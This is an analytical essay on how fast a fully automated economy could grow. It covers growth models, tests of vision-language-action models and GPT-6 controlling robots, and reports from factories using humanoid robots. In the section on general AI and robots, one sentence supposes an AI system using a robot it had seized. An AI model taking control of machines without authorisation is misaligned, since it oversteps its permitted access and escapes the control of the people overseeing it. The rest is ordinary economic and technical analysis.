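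Without fossil fuels, the essay estimates a doubling time closer to two years than one. The series assumes the lower costs forecast for 2030 and estimates a doubling time of about 1.5 years for solar power with four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and said that batteries can be expensive.

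### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only if its mix of industries is already arranged for growth. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output but would be 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from 5 to nearly 20 per cent. Today's economy is therefore like the example with only 30 machines in the steel mills.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest route from the present mix to the fastest one, using a simpler table of 71 sectors and never letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. He uses energy output as a guide to the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and expanding its output takes a lot of capital. If half of all output is reinvested and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles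 again in another 2.3. In a faster version with no delays, there are more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

All these estimates count years from when AI and robots can do every job. Binder notes that he leaves out the time investors would take to respond and the time builders would need to learn to work with robots. But companies may already have shifted towards automation by then, which would shorten the timeline.

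He argues that a hesitant start would cause relatively little delay. In his simple example, a separate robot-run sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives some investment from the ordinary economy. If that investment is 13 per cent of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth only slightly more than doubles the time, because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

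The argument holds only if the small sector grows at the full rate from the beginning. At 0.1 per cent of American GDP, the sector would be too small to include a chip industry, so it would depend on suppliers who still employ people.

### What dollar figures can hide

Binder measures almost everything in dollars, because nobody can track millions of products in tonnes and units. This works only if dollar values correspond to physical capacity, which they don't always do. When he checked 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, Ireland had a doubling time of 0.6 years because multinational companies book profits there, which inflates its output relative to its factories. He excluded Ireland, along with Britain, whose figure also looked too fast and which he attributed to faulty capital data. The other 16 countries had an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour,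 ranging from 1.0 in France to 1.8 in Germany. He found no reliable figures for China, but he expects growth there to be somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour.

Ireland's error was large enough to notice, but an error within a single category might go unnoticed. Binder's capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so each detailed industry is assigned its group's figure. A chip factory therefore counts as needing no more capital per dollar of output than the rest of its group.

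One commenter on the series thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, since chipmaking is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector and said he would look into it. The commenter still doubted that heavy spending could speed up such an industry, and suggested that the limit might appear after several doublings. The averages in the table can't resolve this disagreement, because a small share of total cost doesn't make chips replaceable, just as their low mass didn't make them replaceable in the lunar factory.

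Imports raise the same difficulty. Binder's maximum growth rate is for an economy without foreign trade, so he in effect assumes that American industry could make whatever American firms now import, using the methods of the nearest domestic category. His slower path keeps existing trade and requires only the additional production to be domestic. That is reasonable for a forecast of growth, but it is little help in judging whether the same robots could carry on if foreign suppliers and their workers disappeared, which is the condition in Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency.

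### Building times and factories designed for people

Construction delays limit growth in a way that better machines can't easily overcome. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows this with a single industry that would grow at a rate *r* if new capital worked immediately. If capital takes *T* years to come into use, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r* × e^(−*gT*). If *r* is 1 per year, the industry doubles every eight months with no delay, every 12 months with a half-year delay, and every 20 months with a two-year delay. Doubling the factories' productivity with the two-year delay shortens the doubling time only to about 14 months.

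Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Materials go in gradually, so the average delay between using them and finishing the factory is about half the building time. Once the economy has the right mix of industries, Binder's full model gives a doubling time of about 1.4 years with plants working round the clock, even if the average delay for buildings is two years. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse summarizes his interview with Binder and claims roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The two-year case gives that claim some support, but Binder's faster results in the third part of the series allow no time for permits.

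Those faster results come from changing how factories work. The 2017 production methods include offices, canteens and drivers' cabs, which robots wouldn't need. Removing them and building as fast as anyone has yet managed gives a doubling time of about nine months. Binder then assumes cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, better management and older production methods, which shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. The older methods help because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raised the capital needed for each unit of output. He calculates that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947.

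He calls this part a "grab bag" and is most confident about removing what only human workers need. Going back to older methods makes the result depend more on the starting assumption. In his example, a 1947 steel mill needs fifty workers where a modern one needs five, so robots would have to be good at ten times as much manual work.

### Whether anyone would reinvest so much

No country has come close to these rates. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an essay from the same debate, cites the historical example of South Korea, whose capital stock grew by about 13.2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in five and a half years. According to the essay, a tenfold increase in ten years is infeasible with today's technology because it would be far too expensive. Binder's economy, with a doubling time of 1.2 years, would grow tenfold in about four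 years.

Binder attributes the difference to a lack of workers for extra factories. That is plausible, but it also means that history can't confirm his rates. His fastest path from today's economy requires investment to pass 60 per cent of output within two years and approach 90 per cent within four. He grants that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long. With investment at 30 per cent of output and half-year delays, energy output doubles in 5.3 years and again in another 3.2.

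Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people can want only so many cars. Others answered that states could use it in an arms race, and that factories built to make more factories need no customers. Binder similarly thinks competition between countries would keep investment high. If two equal countries can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years. Consumer demand doesn't affect whether machines could maintain themselves, though it would affect how much automated industry people build.

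The published criticism mostly concerns older forecasts. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes work by Davidson and others that relies on theories in which output rises in step with capital. It predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less. Output also rises in step with capital in Binder's model, and he defends this industry by industry with data on how production works now. This is better support than a formula for the whole economy, at least until ores or sites run short or some unautomated task limits production. The economists Jones and Tonetti build their model around such tasks, with every task essential to total output.

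Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's interview, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's own view is similar. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

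## Laboratory tests of robot foundation models

Forethought and Binder both assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Laboratory tests measure how close today's systems come to that. The most relevant are tests of robot foundation models, large models trained on broad data to control robots across many tasks and often many robot bodies. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a survey of 438 articles, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) trace this work to 2018, when researchers began adding ready-made language and image models to conventional robot controllers. They date the first models that directly produce the robot's movements to 2022 and 2023.

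### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of the newest is π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and runs in a loop (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

1. Cameras photograph the scene from several angles, and sensors record the position of each joint.
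2. A vision-language model, already trained on images and text, processes the photographs together with the instruction. In π0.7 this is Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot carries out the chunk, or often just the first part of it.
5. The cameras take new photographs and the loop starts again.

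The vision-language model supplies general knowledge, such as what a fridge looks like and where its handle is. It has not been trained to move an arm, so the action expert has to learn that from recordings of robots.

A robot can usually make a movement in more than one good way. For example, a gripper can pass a cup on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths hits the cup. A network trained to give a single best guess tends towards that average. Many VLAs avoid this with flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into one definite movement.

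*HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for mixing a recorded movement *X* with random numbers *ε* during training: (1 − *τ*)*X* + *τε*, where *τ* runs from 0 (only the movement) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture, *τ*, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference *ε* − *X*. If the movement is a 10-degree turn of one joint and the random number is −6, the difference is −16.

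To control a robot, the computer starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference a little at a time. In four equal steps, −6 degrees becomes −2, then 2, 6 and 10. Another random starting number could lead to a different valid movement, such as passing the cup on the other side. Diffusion, which some other models use, also removes noise in steps but follows a different schedule.

Long jobs need a further layer of planning. In π0.7, a second model of the same design breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller ones such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then produces a picture of the scene as it should look after that step succeeds, which can show how the arm should hold the handle. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model likewise reasons about the steps and a VLA carries them out. NVIDIA's GR00T models combine a vision-language model with a diffusion-based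 action generator.

A walking humanoid must also keep its balance. The VLA outputs a movement, and a separate controller adjusts it so that the robot doesn't fall. If the controller shifts the trunk while the arm is reaching, the hand may miss its target even though the VLA's movement was correct.

### Where the training data come from

The most direct source of data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the images and joint movements. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and much of the data is unusable. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robbyant collected about 90,000 hours of recordings from 20 kinds of robot for its LingBot-VLA 2.0 model and kept 50,000. Software discarded recordings that were jerky or in which the robot hardly moved, and people removed those in which the video did not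 match the recorded joint positions.

The remaining data also cover actions unevenly. Moving an object from one place to another is among the most common actions in Robbyant's recordings, while cutting, folding and stirring are rare. A model trained on these recordings would learn from far more examples of tidying than of unusual manual work.

First-person videos are cheaper and more varied, but they don't record joint movements. Robbyant used software to estimate the position of the hands in each frame, and kept about 10,000 of 20,000 hours. Simulation can produce any amount of practice, but it is weak at contact because simulated objects don't slip, bend and catch exactly as real ones do.

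Robots can also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on attempts by robots that had learned this way, along with failures and clumsy human demonstrations. Because plain imitation would have copied the mistakes, the company labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any errors. When π0.7 runs, the prompt specifies fast, high-quality work without errors. Ai and colleagues claim that the model operates an espresso machine about as well as specialised models trained with reinforcement learning for such tasks.

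World-action models make better use of video because they predict what the camera will see next as well as what the robot should do. They can learn from ordinary footage how objects move, slip and fall, and then need fewer robot recordings to connect those predictions with the robot's movements. The research group Joy Future Academy measured the benefit in *ZimaBlue* (2026) on real-robot tasks that were absent from the training data.

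| Training data | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 300 hours from the robot used in the test | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours from several kinds of robot | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

Doubling the video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours cut the failure rate by a third, from 33.1 to 22.2 per cent. If each further doubling had the same effect, six more would raise the success rate to about 98 per cent and require 7.7 million hours of video. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and the group tested its own model, but the result shows that footage without robots can improve a robot's work.

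Predicting video takes time, which is a problem when an object is slipping. ZimaBlue therefore uses a large, slow network to make the predictions and a small, fast one that reuses them to choose movements about 30 times a second. Yang and colleagues, who work mainly at the humanoid maker LimX Dynamics, extended the same kind of model to the balance problem. Their version proposes a movement and also predicts where the body will actually end up. On a task that involved picking up sweets, it succeeded in 70.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 43.3 per cent for an existing world-action model.

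### An independent test on real robots

Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.7 model folded a T-shirt with a type of robot on which it had not been trained to do laundry. It performed about as well as expert operators who were steering that robot for the first time. This is impressive if it holds generally, but the company chose the tasks and ran the trials itself.

Results can fall sharply when conditions change. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the developers' own model succeeded in 53.9 per cent of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3 per cent under unfamiliar ones. Another model, DreamZero, completed fewer than 5 per cent of its tasks but scored 34 out of 100 for partial progress. A short video of partial progress may make a robot look more capable than it is.

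*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the National University of Singapore, is probably the strongest independent test of 2026 on real robots. Between mid-September and late October, full-time operators ran trials at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They compared five VLAs and three general AI models on four kinds of robot, from a cheap single arm to the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid.

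In one part of the test, the systems attempted tasks they had not been trained for. In each of 5,699 comparisons, operators ran two systems in turn without knowing which was which, using the same robot, objects and time limit. The general AI models did about as well as the specialised VLAs, but none of the eight systems completed tasks reliably.

In the other part, each VLA trained on the same 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task. The 20 tasks, five for each kind of robot, included stacking cups, closing a microwave door, folding towels and pouring liquid. The newest GR00T model, N1.7, came first on the cheap arm. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, led on a research arm and on a two-armed robot. On the humanoid, no VLA completed any of the five tasks even once. On average, the best got 23.2 per cent of the way through a task and the worst 13.3 per cent.

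The models ranked very differently on different robots. Agreement between the rankings was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no agreement. Models that did well without extra training often did poorly after it, and vice versa. A good result on one robot is therefore weak evidence about another, even though these models are meant to work on many kinds of robot. The humanoid result is also worse than it looks, because the team collected the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so both the place and the machine were familiar.

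### GPT-6 in direct control of a robot

General AI models had done well in those trials without any of the training that VLAs need. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reports more than 2,000 trials of one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulation and on a real robot. The researchers did not train it further or connect it to a VLA.

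GPT-6 controlled the robot through a few software tools. One supplied camera images and the robot's position, and another could supply a demonstration. A third moved an arm by the distance and angle GPT-6 specified, and opened or closed the gripper. Ordinary control software worked out the joint movements and rejected impossible ones. After each movement, GPT-6 received new images and a report of how far the arm was from its target, then chose the next movement. In simulation it could also check whether the task was complete, which is usually harder for a robot at work.

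#### Results in simulation

The team ran GPT-6 on 164 tasks from five existing benchmarks, with 10 or 20 attempts at each. It compared the results with those of models trained on robot data.

| Benchmark | Main difficulty | GPT-6 | A strong trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Changes in layout, lighting and camera position | 83.5% | 85.5% (starVLA-π) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Using two arms | 76.0% | 66.8% (OpenWAM-α) |
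| UniVTAC | Contact and insertion, with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% (FTP-1) |
| RoboDojo | Memory, precision and long tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Hands with many joints | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α) |

Zhou and colleagues call this performance "zero-shot", which normally means the model has seen no examples. In these runs, however, GPT-6 received a demonstration in its prompt, with video frames, written steps and recorded movements. In a separate experiment on five tasks, it succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts without a demonstration, 86 per cent with a full one, and 46 per cent when shown only the first and last frames. Written steps helped more than video, and adding the recorded movements helped further.

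GPT-6 was better at working out what to do than at doing it. It completed equations with the right symbol and remembered which coloured block was under which cup. It succeeded in 73 per cent of tasks that depended mainly on understanding the instruction, but only 36 per cent of those that needed precision. Part of this difference comes from the mix of benchmarks, because on RoboTwin alone it succeeded in 77.5 per cent of precision tasks.

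The tasks closest to repair work were in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to be more demanding than earlier ones. A non-profit foundation runs its leaderboard without commercial funding. GPT-6 had the highest score in the comparison, 26.9 per cent. It succeeded in 11 of 120 attempts at a group of tasks that included fastening screws and turning a key, and in 33 of 210 attempts at a group that included inserting tubes and plugging in a charger.

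The team then built 36 scenes in which the instruction was simple but the movement was awkward, such as turning a long bar to fit through a gap or standing a book in a narrow slot. GPT-6 succeeded in 4 of the 36 without a demonstration and in 18 with one. It often chose a movement that made sense on its own but interfered with the next one. In a LIBERO-Plus task, for example, it opened a drawer that then blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put in the drawer.

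#### Results on a real robot

The real robot had a wheeled base, a torso, two arms and two-fingered grippers. The team ran each task five times without a demonstration and five times after showing GPT-6 one demonstration of a similar task.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a small block on a plate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango next to a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
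| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour objects from a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The mango was too long for the gripper to hold lengthwise, and the peach blocked an approach from directly above. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 sometimes tried the lengthwise grip anyway. After seeing a demonstration of pouring, it tipped two objects into the drawer at once, which nobody had shown it. Another time, it knocked over the whole shelf.

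The number of trials is small. A robot that succeeds 55 per cent of the time would still get five out of five about one time in 20. The improvement from 10 to 20 successes is too large to dismiss as luck, but the true success rate with a demonstration could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent, and that range applies only to these five tasks.

GPT-6 was also very slow. Its attempts took an average of 7.8 minutes in LIBERO-Plus and 28 minutes in RoboDojo, and some attempts on the real robot took about 20 minutes. The trained starVLA models needed less than a minute per attempt in LIBERO-Plus.

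### Does progress in general AI carry over to robots?

Binder argued that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. The GPT-6 results partly support him. GPT-6, which was given no robot training by the experimenters, beat specialised models on three of the five benchmarks, and Nguyen's blind comparisons on real robots also favoured general models as a group. If this continues, robots could improve whenever general AI does, without more robot recordings. It would also be easier for an AI system to use an unfamiliar robot, including one it had seized.

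Zhou's team tested only one model, so the results don't show how fast this is happening. Establishing a trend would require comparing the model with its predecessors on the same tasks and tools. The team also didn't examine whether OpenAI's training data already included recordings of robots.

Some of the improvement may come from better interfaces between models and robots. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had general models steer robots with simple commands, such as a small step in one direction, which software for each robot turned into motion. They report better results than with several VLAs and argue that the right set of commands can let models use abilities they already have. If so, finding good interfaces would bring a one-time gain, and later progress would depend on the models.

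Better tools may also help with foresight, where GPT-6 was weak. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a general model rehearses each movement first. Planning software checks whether the arm can reach the target without a collision and shows a see-through robot in the proposed position, which the model can then correct. This system succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts on LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark, against 72.0 per cent for an earlier system that also used a general model. Training a small model with 9 billion parameters on records of the system at work raised the small model's success on unfamiliar tasks from 1.7 to 43.3 per cent. Smaller models usually run faster, so this could reduce the delays, but the small model is so far considerably less reliable.

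Knowledge from general training carried over least to dexterous hands. GPT-6 scored 19 per cent with them, while a model trained on robot data scored 60.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the hands' many joints and points of contact make each movement harder to reason out, but note that the scores alone can't prove this.

### Small errors in long tasks

A robot that rarely fails at a single step can still fail at most long jobs. If it completes each step 98 per cent of the time and can't recover from errors, it finishes a 50-step job about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To finish 95 per cent of such jobs, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.9 per cent of the time.

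If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, it completes about 98 per cent of 50-step jobs. If half of its failures can't be fixed, such as a part dropped into the machine or a stripped screw, it completes about 60 per cent. Improving a robot's ability to notice and undo mistakes may therefore help as much as making its movements more accurate.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but they often aren't. A crooked grip in one step makes the next step harder, and a robot that fails because it misunderstood the part will probably fail again when it retries. GPT-6 also had a limited number of movements for each task, and its repeated corrections used them up, so some attempts ended before the last step.

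With one demonstration, GPT-6 succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts at the five short tasks on the real robot. At that rate, a job made up of five such tasks in a row would succeed about a third of the time. Replacing a pump might involve isolating it, draining it, undoing a dozen bolts, lifting the old pump out and aligning the new one, and most of those tasks have several steps.

### Are bodies or control the bottleneck?

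Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, thinks companies are neglecting touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Video of a person working doesn't record what that person feels, and engineers have established ways to record sound and images but not touch. If Brooks is right, more video will not produce a robot that can do fine manual work.

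Zhou's team tested GPT-6 on five simulated tasks, such as inserting an HDMI plug. It succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts with cameras alone and 16 per cent with touch alone. With both, it succeeded in 30 per cent when the touch data came as images and 50 per cent when they came as written force readings.

Brooks is therefore right that vision isn't enough for such work. But the reading that helped most gave only the force in three directions, far less than a human hand senses. Half the attempts still failed, perhaps because the model needed finer touch sensing or used the information badly. The contact was also simulated, and simulators are least accurate about contact.

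Others reply that many jobs don't need a human-like hand. Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry and peel vegetables with simple grippers, and Lee and Binder pointed out that people could redesign machines and tools to suit robots. Simple grippers also avoid the many small precision gears that dexterous hands need. This argument is stronger for new factories than for existing facilities, where a robot has to reach bolts wherever the original engineers put them.

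Teleoperation can test a robot's body separately from its control, because if a person can do a task by steering the robot, its body is good enough for that task. In the RoboColosseum trials, operators steered the G1 humanoid through 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, but the VLAs trained on those demonstrations never completed any of the tasks. For those tasks at least, the robot was limited by its control rather than its body. The researchers presumably chose tasks that operators could manage, so this is not evidence that the same body could replace a bearing.

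Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main shortage is data for learning control. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year Data Gap in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. By comparison, Robbyant's 50,000 hours of robot recordings amount to less than six years, and the 120,000 hours of video used for ZimaBlue to about 14 years.

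Hours of reading and hours of video aren't equivalent, however. A robot foundation model starts with a vision-language model that has already learned from text and images, so it doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. ZimaBlue's gains suggest that video can replace some of the robot data, and GPT-6 often needed only one demonstration. But the general models were weakest at precise and awkward movements, which recordings of robots would teach.

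Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they collect data as they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots, each recording 16 hours a day, would gather 100,000 years of data in about 18 months. Most of the data might be repetitive, because a robot that moves boxes all day records very little about repairing a conveyor. The proposal also depends on the robots being useful enough for companies to buy before the data have improved them much.

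### Conditions that laboratory trials leave out

None of the tasks described here required a robot to diagnose and repair a worn machine. The trials lasted minutes, so they provide no evidence of how often grippers break or motors overheat in a year of work. Those failure rates affect how many replacement robots a fleet needs.

Laboratories also run too few trials to establish the reliability that long jobs require. Testers would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At GPT-6's average speed on LIBERO-Plus, that many attempts at a single task would take 16 days of continuous testing.

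Each trial also takes a lot of human work. For RoboColosseum, up to 30 full-time operators set out the objects, started the robots and judged the results. When GPT-6 knocked over the shelf, the team could record a failure, stand the shelf up and begin again. A robot working alone would have to pick up the shelf and everything that had been on it before continuing.

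## Reports from factories and warehouses that use humanoid robots

A few companies now have humanoids that repeat one job for weeks or months in workplaces with oil stains and passing workers. Most of the published figures come from the robots' makers and need careful reading, but they give some idea of how long the robots work, how often they fail and which jobs companies give them.

Five deployments have enough public detail to compare. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes robots from the Chinese company Leju at ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel bearings for cars. The American company Figure reports on its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Robots from Agility Robotics, also American, move totes (plastic storage bins) at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Georgia and at a Toyota plant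 in Ontario. AgiBot, a Chinese maker, tested its robots on a tablet-computer line at Longcheer Technology. A dash in the table marks a number that doesn't appear to be public.

| | ZhaoFeng | BMW | GXO | Toyota Canada | Longcheer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Leju Kuavo | Figure 02 | Agility Digit | Agility Digit | AgiBot |
| Task | Loading metal parts | Loading sheet metal for welding | Moving totes | Moving totes | Loading, unloading and transfer |
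| Robots | 15 | Probably one at a time | A "small fleet" | 3, then 7 | 8 |
| Period | About a year | 11 months | From June 2024 | A year's pilot, then a contract | Six days |
| Hours worked | About 1,000 | Over 1,250 | – | – | Up to 144 each |
| Items handled | Over 60,000 | Over 90,000 | Over 100,000 | – | – |
| Success rate | Over 98% | Target over 99% | – | – | 100% at telling good products from faulty ones |
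| Robot's cycle time | 35–40 seconds | Target 84 seconds for three parts | – | – | – |
| Worker's cycle time | About 15 seconds | – | – | – | – |
| Interventions | – | Target zero per shift | – | – | – |
| Source of figures | The companies, through the press | Figure | Agility | Press reports | AgiBot |

### A year at a bearing factory

At ZhaoFeng, each robot picks up metal parts and places them in a workstation. At first, the robots' hands could not hold the parts steadily. Correcting this took about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated changes to the grip force and the software. The robots now handle more than ten types of part.

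City News Service does not specify whether the 1,000 hours are for each robot or for all 15 together. The number of parts suggests that they are the combined total. Sixty thousand parts in 1,000 hours is one a minute, which is roughly what a single robot would manage if it needed 35 to 40 seconds for each load and waited a little between loads.

| If the 1,000 hours are | Hours per robot | Share of a full year | Parts per robot per hour |
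|---|---|---|---|
| The total for the fleet | 67 | 0.8% | 60 |
| Each robot's own | 1,000 | 11% | 4 |

The fleet total is the more likely meaning, because a robot that handled four parts an hour would stand idle about 95 per cent of the time. The larger figure could be right if the 15 workstations are successive steps on one line. Several robots may then have handled each finished part, and 60,000 parts could mean as many as 900,000 loads. City News Service mentions no such arrangement. Kiến Thức's *15 robot hình người Trung Quốc chậm hơn công nhân 2,7 lần*, a Vietnamese report on the same robots, describes the work as a trial of about 1,000 hours, intended partly to collect training data. That description fits occasional use better than regular shifts.

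If the 1,000 hours is per robot, each robot worked only about half as many hours as a full-time worker does in a year. If it is the total for the fleet, each worked for less than two ordinary weeks. Neither amount provides much evidence about how long the robots last. City News Service reports that the average time between breakdowns has "met required standards" but gives no number.

A success rate of 98 per cent means one failed load in 50. At 35 to 40 seconds a load, a robot working without a break would fail about once every half hour, and a workshop with 15 of them would have a failure roughly every two minutes. The true success rate may be a little higher, since 98 per cent is the minimum claimed.

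Failed loads are more serious if each one blocks the workstation until a person clears it. In that case, if everyone left, half of the robots would stop within about 20 minutes, and the last would stop after an hour and three quarters on average. If the robots could correct nine in ten failures themselves, those times would rise to about three and a half hours and 17 hours. Kiến Thức reports that the robots adjust their movements when a part has shifted, which reduces the need for help, but it doesn't report how often people still step in.

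The robots are also slow. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds, and a robot needs around 20 hours to match that worker's eight-hour shift. Forethought assumed that a robot working three times a person's hours would replace six workers. At ZhaoFeng's speeds, it would replace about 1.2. The companies are aiming for 15 seconds per part, which would raise that to three workers.

A fixed robotic arm can do a cycle in ten seconds. According to City News Service, factories consider humanoids anyway because small and medium-sized firms change their production lines often and can't easily adapt an arm each time. At ZhaoFeng, though, the humanoids do only one kind of task, on rings 80 to 120 millimetres across.

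### BMW's welding station

Figure's robot at BMW took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. It had to place each part to within 5 millimetres. Figure says the robot ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but on that schedule a single robot would complete the 1,250 hours of operation in 25 weeks, about half of the 11-month deployment.

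Figure and BMW initially gave different accounts of how many robots were in use. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked in the plant at a time, and outside production hours. The work later moved to live production, but *BMW Aktie*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, still describes the whole project as one robot at one station with one clearly defined job.

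*Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech analysis by Volný, calculates that the robot loaded just under 72 parts an hour. It adds that nobody can tell whether this is fast, because carmakers publish almost no comparisons with human workers. But the pace can be compared with Figure's own target of 84 seconds per cycle. Each cycle involved three parts, so the robot averaged one cycle about every two and a half minutes. These totals don't show that it met the target, though it may have spent time waiting for the line. The 90,000 parts it loaded make 30,000 cycles, about one for each of the 30,000 cars it helped to build.

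Figure also set targets for accuracy and interventions but did not publish the results. The robot was meant to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles, and nobody was meant to have to pause or reset it during a shift. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs. Here’s the ROI* nevertheless lists more than 99 per cent accuracy and 84-second cycles as achievements. At exactly 99 per cent and 84 seconds, a ten-hour shift would include about four faulty cycles, so the robot would also have to correct most of its own mistakes to complete a shift without interventions.

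The forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure blames the joints, wiring and heat packed into a small space, and it removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model. It describes hardware failures as minimal but doesn't give a count. Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü* reports that Figure stopped using the old model on 30 September 2026 and sent most of the remaining robots to a foundry in Finland for recycling, because their special parts were hard to remove. Figure retired the robots to replace them with a newer model, so the retirement date doesn't show how long they could have lasted. Recycling most of them does mean that the replacements used few salvaged parts.

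The newer model, Figure 03, started a harder job at Spartanburg in 2026. It takes parts that arrive jumbled in large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs, which carmakers call sequencing. It also pulls a heavy cart, so it has to co-ordinate its hands and feet. Figure calls the work a "first demonstration" in *F.03 Arrives at BMW*. BMW's announcement, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives no hours, speeds or number of robots. BMW is still testing whether the job justifies using humanoids permanently in its logistics, according to BMWBlog's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026).

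Figure has published more about its own package-sorting experiment. Yeniçağ reports that in May 2026 the company's robots sorted 249,560 packages in about 200 hours of live video, or about one every three seconds, taking turns to recharge after three or four hours. The experiment shows that Figure can keep a sorting job going for over a week by rotating robots, but it did not take place on a customer's production line.

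### Totes and tablets

In *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (November 2025), Agility announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse, which the company considers a crucial milestone. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), the robots lift totes on and off small mobile robots, load conveyors and stack containers.

The total averages only about 270 totes per working day, counting from the commercial agreement, which Crowe (2024) dates to 27 June 2024 in *Agility Robotics’ Digit humanoid lands first official job*, about 17 months before the announcement. If moving a tote took a minute, one robot could do a day's work in four and a half hours, and GXO was using several, according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*. The daily average would be lower still if Agility's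 total included totes from the 2023 pilot.

Toyota's experience is better evidence in one respect, because the company paid for more robots after seeing them work. Its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, used three Digits for a year to load totes onto automated carts, then signed a contract for four more, according to Live in the Future's *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 13,000 Units Last Year*. The same article notes that mistakes in this job have little consequence. A dropped tote does no damage, and a person can put a missed one on the next run.

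Batteries also limit how much Digit can do. Live in the Future reports that at Amazon, Digit worked for 30 minutes and then recharged for nine minutes. At that rate, it could work at most 18 and a half hours a day, even if it never stopped for faults. Companies can cover the gaps with spare robots, as Figure did in its sorting experiment.

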